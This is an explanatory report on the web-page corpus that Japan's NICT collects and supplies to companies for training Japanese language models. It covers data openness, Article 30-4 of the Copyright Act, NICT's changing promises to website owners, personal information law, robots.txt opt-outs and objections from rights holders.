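Ohtake said that NICT's own model could write fake news and scripts for telephone fraud, and that a model need not be very accurate to do so. He opposed deleting suspect material automatically because this could easily become censorship. He preferred to have many different models generate opposing arguments and let people decide. This approach is a good reason for Japan to have some models of its own, but it also requires foreign models.

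Ohtake and Torisawa both said that Japan is behind in computing power and that its Japanese data is one of the few ways it can win. But training on more data takes more computing power, which may be why Preferred Networks used less than a trillion Japanese tokens. A very large corpus still helps a developer with limited computing power because it allows a stricter choice of text, though for this purpose the quality of the selection matters more than the total size of the corpus.

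### Should the data be open?

Ohtake wanted to keep Japan's data and models from leaving the country, and so doubted that releasing them as open source was wise. This fits MIC's wish to favour development inside Japan. Foreign companies can crawl the Japanese web themselves, but not pages that disappeared years ago. NICT's older pages may therefore give its partners an advantage, as long as NICT doesn't give them to everyone.

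In practice, the partnership with Preferred Networks has been less strict about models than Ohtake was. Anyone in the world who accepts the licence can download PLaMo 3 NICT from Hugging Face, an American company's site. The training text stays in Japan, but users abroad can get the trained weights, which contain much of what the model learned from it.

NII takes the opposite approach, also in the name of national independence. In *「生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発拠点形成事業」令和7年度実績報告*, its director, Kurohashi (2026), described a project that publishes its training data and methods so that researchers can study how LLMs work. He also wants the project to train AI developers and cooperate with other countries building their own models. NII had earlier published the pretraining data of a 172-billion-parameter model, according to *オープンかつ日本語に強いGPT-3級大規模言語モデルの構築* by NEDO, the state agency that funded the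 work. In September 2026, NII released the LLM-jp-4.1 models under a licence that permits commercial use, along with the examples used to tune them (NII, *大規模言語モデル「LLM-jp-4.1」シリーズを公開*, 2026).

As a result, two publicly funded Japanese projects have difficulty sharing data. NII wanted a corpus for LLM-jp-4 that third parties could also obtain. It thanked the National Institute for Japanese Language and Linguistics for a web corpus and the National Diet Library for a list of website addresses. It did not mention NICT, whose restricted text would not have met that requirement.

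The better policy depends on which of NICT's aims matters most. Restricting the data makes sense if the aim is to give Japanese companies an advantage and keep their customers' money in Japan. But if the main worry is that foreign models contain too little information about Japan, restricting the data makes the problem worse, and the most direct remedy would be to give their developers more Japanese text. Ohtake made both arguments without discussing the conflict between them.

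South Korea's approach falls between open release and supply to selected partners. In August 2026 its science ministry published 29 datasets, totalling about 1.56 trillion tokens, that five teams had built with state money for a national AI project. Companies, researchers and students in the country can download them for free, as Choi (2026) reported in *과기정통부, '독파모' 학습 데이터 29종 개방*. The teams had to hand over the data as a condition of taking part. Officials checked it for personal information and harmful content, and left out anything whose licence restricted sharing. NICT could not easily screen its corpus by licence in the same way, because the corpus consists largely of web pages whose owners never gave it a licence.

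## Does the law allow NICT to collect and pass on the pages, and what do rights holders object to?

Japanese copyright law probably allows most of what NICT does with the pages, including giving copies to companies that train commercial models. Personal information law and a promise NICT made to website owners are bigger obstacles. Until July 2024, NICT told the owners that it was not collecting their pages for business use. By a rough estimate, it collected more than four-fifths of the pages behind the corpus while that promise was in place.

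MIC planned in 2023 to resolve the programme's legal questions, but neither it nor NICT appears to have published any legal reasoning since. In its current notice to website owners, NICT says only that it may pass pages on "to the extent permitted by law".

### What Article 30-4 allows

Japan introduced a copyright exception for data analysis in 2009, according to Ueno's *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan*. Lawmakers later widened it, and the present version, Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, took effect in January 2019. It allows anyone to use a work in any way, as far as necessary, for purposes other than "enjoying" the thoughts or feelings the work expresses or letting someone else enjoy them. The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright, interprets enjoyment in its 2019 guidance as the intellectual or emotional satisfaction that people get from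 reading, watching or listening. Under this interpretation, someone who only counts the words in a novel is not enjoying it.

One of the uses the article lists as meeting this test is data analysis, which means extracting, comparing, classifying or otherwise statistically analysing the language, sounds, images or other elements of a large number of works. Training an LLM normally counts, because software adjusts the model's weights to patterns in the text and nobody reads the text for its own sake.

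A proviso excludes uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, given the nature or purpose of the work or the circumstances of the use. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) explains that the exception otherwise covers commercial use, does not require lawful access to the work and gives rights holders no way to opt out. European Union law requires lawful access and lets rights holders opt their works out of commercial data mining.

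In 2023 many people were unsure how these rules applied to generative AI. An expert council set out an interpretation so that they would not have to wait for court precedents, according to the Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan*. The council revised its draft after receiving nearly 25,000 comments (National Law Review's *Japan’s New Draft Guidelines on AI and Copyright* (2024) compares the versions). It published the final "General Understanding on AI and Copyright" on 15 March 2024. The document is an important practical reference but does not bind the courts, as Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) notes.

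### From crawling to commercial training

NICT copies whole pages and stores them for years. This copying fits the exception for data analysis as long as NICT keeps the pages for software to analyse. Showing passages to people is a different use, because people can enjoy reading them. NICT's 2023 copyright-checking tool raised this problem.

Filtering is the easiest step to justify. NICT's software classifies text, which is one of the operations the Act lists. The workers who labelled 15,000 pages read them only to judge whether the text was useful for training, which hardly counts as enjoyment under the Act.

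Giving the text to a company is a new use of every work in it. Chambers reads the words "in any way" as covering even providing works to third parties. Article 47-7 of the Act allows people to transfer copies made under Article 30-4 to the public, unless the purpose is for someone to enjoy the works. NICT may therefore give a developer text to train a model, but not to republish the pages or build an online library. A research contract can hold the recipient to that purpose, which NICT could not do if it released the text openly.

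Japanese universities face the same problem on a smaller scale. Kyushu University's *KOOU研究支援人材の資質向上WG/研究データ管理・利活用WG合同ワークショップ資料（2025）* (2025) has a training exercise about a laboratory that has crawled 600 gigabytes of Japanese text and wants to publish it. The exercise treats collecting the text as probably lawful but redistributing it in full as risky. It suggests either giving the text only to approved applicants or distributing a list from which recipients can collect the pages themselves. NICT's arrangement resembles the first option. The second would not work for many of NICT's older pages, which have disappeared from the web.

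Article 30-4 also covers the company's own training, even if the company sells the resulting model. AXIES, an association of Japanese universities concerned with information technology, summarises the agency's exceptions in its teaching material. A developer loses the protection if it deliberately overtrains a model to produce works similar to the training data, trains it to produce a particular creator's expression, or feeds it existing works as it answers in order to generate similar ones. General pretraining on the NICT corpus involves none of these, but a company could lose the protection later, for instance by tuning its model to reproduce one novelist's prose.

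### When the proviso could apply

The agency's clearest example of unreasonable harm is copying, without permission, a database that its owner sells for AI training, because the copier takes what the owner is trying to sell. An ordinary newspaper page is not such a database, but a newspaper may sell its articles as a dataset and also publish them online, where a crawler could gather much of the same material.

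Under the General Understanding, an owner's refusal alone does not exclude a site from Article 30-4. However, a robots.txt block on AI crawlers, together with the owner's past business, may suggest that the owner plans to sell a dataset for analysis. Evading the block could then harm that future market. NICT says ICC-Crawler obeys robots.txt, so it should avoid this problem when it collects pages.

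The law is less clear on whether NICT may pass on pages that it collected before a site blocked its crawler. Suppose a newspaper blocked ICC-Crawler in 2024 and then began to sell its archive to AI developers. NICT could still have the newspaper's articles from 2015 and could give them to a company today. The newspaper might argue that the handover is a separate use of its work and costs it a sale. The official example does not settle this, because it concerns someone who evades an existing block.

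Pirated copies are another weakness. In its 2024 overview of the General Understanding, the agency warns developers about collecting data from piracy sites, as Hugging Face's *Not Legal Advice on AI Training Data in Japan* points out. A developer that knowingly collects from such sites is more likely to bear responsibility if its model later infringes copyright. ICC-Crawler collects 20 million pages a day, so it almost certainly picks up some pirated text. NICT has not described any filter for pirated text, and none of the four kinds of processing it planned to add in 2024 was aimed at piracy.

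### Two promises to website owners

NICT has two notices about how it uses the pages. *ICC-Crawler Introduction* covers the pages it collected earlier, and *ICC-Crawler* covers those it collected later.

| | Collected up to 10 July 2024 | Collected from 11 July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Research only, "not for any business use" | Research and development, and related activities |
| Supply to companies | Not mentioned | Allowed for joint research, the companies' own research and development, or their use of NICT's results |
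| Estimated share of the 70 billion pages | At least 57 billion (82%) | At most 13 billion (18%) |

The page counts are estimates based on the rate Torisawa gave, about 20 million pages a day. At that rate, NICT would have collected 12.6 billion pages between 11 July 2024 and the end of March 2026. The share of newer pages would be smaller if NICT had not yet processed all of them.

The corpus that NICT was offering companies in March 2025 relied even more on older pages. NICT had built it by September 2024 from 38.1 billion pages, of which at most 1.6 billion were new. NICT had therefore collected at least 95% of the pages while telling website owners that it did not collect pages for business.

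MIC limited supply to joint research because of the purpose stated in the old notice. Joint research with a company is still research, so NICT can argue that it keeps to that purpose. That argument is harder to make for a product on sale, such as Preferred Networks' PLaMo 3.0 Prime. If the product is the company's own development, as NICT maintains, the business use of the pages is indirect, but a website owner who relied on the old notice may see little difference.

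Breaking the promise would not in itself infringe copyright, because Article 30-4 does not depend on what a crawler's operator has announced. But it would damage website owners' trust, which NICT needs because they can block its crawler.

NICT could avoid the problem by supplying only newer pages for commercial work. At the corpus's average of 630 bytes per page, the newer pages would provide up to 7.9 terabytes of text, more than the roughly 5.6 terabytes of Japanese text used to train the PLaMo 3 model made with NICT. NICT has not said whether it separates newer pages from older ones when it supplies data.

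### Personal information

The purpose of collection matters more under Japan's personal information law, which generally restricts organisations to the purposes they have specified. In *Regarding the use of personal information from publicly available data*, NICT acknowledges that the pages it collects may contain personal information and that it may pass them to third parties.

An organisation normally needs a person's consent to acquire sensitive information about them, such as a medical history or criminal record. There are exceptions, including for information the person has made public. It also normally needs consent to give personal data to a third party. Kurita, in *AI・機械学習と個人の権利*, warns that finding and asking each person concerned could make training on crawled pages prohibitively expensive. He also reports a concern that constant requests would make consent meaningless because people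 would agree without thinking.

Under an exception in personal information law, an academic institution may share personal data without consent when it and the recipient are doing academic research together, unless this would unjustly harm the people concerned. NICT's joint research seems to fit this exception well, assuming that NICT counts as an academic institution. Copyright law does not require joint research, so personal information law better explains why it matters that NICT supplies the pages this way. This is an inference, because MIC listed personal information law among the unresolved questions without citing the exception.

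How far the rule on sharing applies to a web corpus is also debatable. The rule covers personal data, meaning information in a collection organised so that particular people can be looked up, and billions of unsorted passages may not qualify. The rule on acquiring sensitive information does not depend on how the text is organised.

In June 2023, Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, told OpenAI to try to keep sensitive information out of the data it collected for training, and to reduce whatever remained before turning the data into a training set. NICT's choice to leave some personal information in the corpus does not necessarily conflict with this, because most names and addresses are not sensitive in the legal sense. But NICT would need a filter that separates sensitive information from other personal information, and in September 2024 it was still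 only planning to add detection of personal information.

In 2025 the commission set out plans to drop the consent requirement where information is used only to produce statistics, a category that includes some AI development. Such an exception could help NICT supply text to companies outside joint research, as long as they used it only for training and not to look people up.

### How website owners can opt out

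A website owner can add two lines to robots.txt to block ICC-Crawler from the whole site. Owners can also block particular folders or file types, or write to NICT, which promises to stop visiting a site on request. NICT applies the same policy to pages that its researchers collect by hand.

Under the older notice, a request takes effect only "from then onwards". NICT does not offer in either notice to delete pages it already has, or to remove them from text it has supplied to companies. The archive may therefore still contain years of pages from a site whose owner blocks the crawler now.

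The opt-out is also available only to whoever controls the website. A novelist cannot use robots.txt to block a fan site that has copied a chapter, nor can a person use it to remove their name from someone else's blog. Even website owners may not know about the crawler. When a member of the public asked how to block it, officials replied that the crawler leaves a message in the web server's log with the address of NICT's notice. Many people who run small websites will never check these logs, though professional administrators may.

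### What rights holders object to

Most objections concern AI training in general. In August 2023 Japan's newspaper, magazine, book and photography associations issued a joint statement criticising Article 30-4. They argued that lawmakers wrote it before today's generative AI existed and that it did not protect rights holders well enough. Publishers could sell licences if developers needed permission, so they have a commercial interest in the matter. Narihara's *生成AIとメディアのエコシステム構築に向けた法的課題* describes a problem for both sides, because generative AI may compete with the media but developers also need the articles that the media produce. The law does not yet settle how the media should share in the profits.

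Newspapers have also gone to court, though not against NICT. In August 2025 the Yomiuri Shimbun sued Perplexity, an American company whose search engine answers questions using text from web pages. Nikkei and the Asahi Shimbun sued the company later that month, alleging among other things that it had ignored their robots.txt settings. Perplexity's service retrieves current articles and may take readers from the newspapers, so a ruling on it would not necessarily apply to pretraining. A ruling on robots.txt, however, could affect every crawler in Japan.

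Complaints aimed at NICT are rarer. The best record of them comes from MIC's consultation in April and May 2025 on the draft report about NICT's next goals. The consultation drew 112 submissions, 107 from individuals and five from organisations, none of which was a newspaper or publisher. People who oppose generative AI had more reason to respond than people who do not, so the responses do not measure public opinion.

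One of the organisations, the Nippon Anime and Film Culture Association, objected to a reading of the law that makes using works without compensation the default. It asked for clear opt-out rights and fair rules for the use of works when NICT supports AI research. An individual argued that a national institution should not openly scrape other people's blogs and home pages. Another asked how NICT obtained permission, and wrote that the state could not freely use whatever was on the web.

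A third asked what NICT did about pirated pages, and whether it thought secrecy was enough because rights holders could not see the data and so could not sue over it. This is a fair criticism of a closed corpus. NICT's 2023 prototype could trace a sentence to its source page, so it should be technically possible to let authors check whether their work is in the corpus.

The committee that drafted the report gave much the same answer to several of these complaints. It wrote that copyright law permits crawling within certain limits, and that it understood NICT was keeping within them. It did not mention Article 30-4, say what the limits are or separately discuss passing the pages to companies. It told the anime association that protecting creators was important but that the law on generative AI was outside the consultation. It answered the question about piracy by citing NICT's plans for high-quality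 data and for testing LLMs, and did not address pirated text.

Two of the organisations supported NICT's data work. TELESA backed supplying Japanese text to domestic companies, and SoftBank asked for help collecting and preparing it. SoftBank had an interest in this work, as its subsidiary SB Intuitions later became one of NICT's partners.

Developers generally defend the present law as good for creators too. JANE (2024), a business association, told the Agency for Cultural Affairs that AI needs a steady supply of good creative work and that creators and developers should build a relationship that benefits both. It also said most AI developers respect robots.txt. If so, developers would lose little from a law that required them to respect it.

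The demand for consent is harder to meet. Several commenters wanted Japan to train its models only on works whose owners had agreed. One argued that a model trained only on licensed data should be possible, since the draft report itself praised small, efficient models. That may well be true, but NICT could not ask permission for 70 billion pages, so the corpus would have to be far smaller. Kurita adds that letting owners withdraw their text could make models less accurate and help misinformation spread, but he also regards the right to refuse and negotiate a price as an important protection for creators' economic independence.

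A government could pay creators without needing each one's consent, by taxing or charging developers and sharing out the money. Watanabe's *生成AIをめぐるデータガバナンス* sets out the economic case for free use: cheap training data lowers development costs, encourages competition and helps people find uses for AI sooner. But he recognises that some people whose works are used for training may lose money. This conflict is easy to see in NICT's corpus, because public money pays for cleaning the text and companies can profit from the models, while the writers receive nothing. If NICT began to charge for the corpus, it would be harder to explain why the writers got none of the money.
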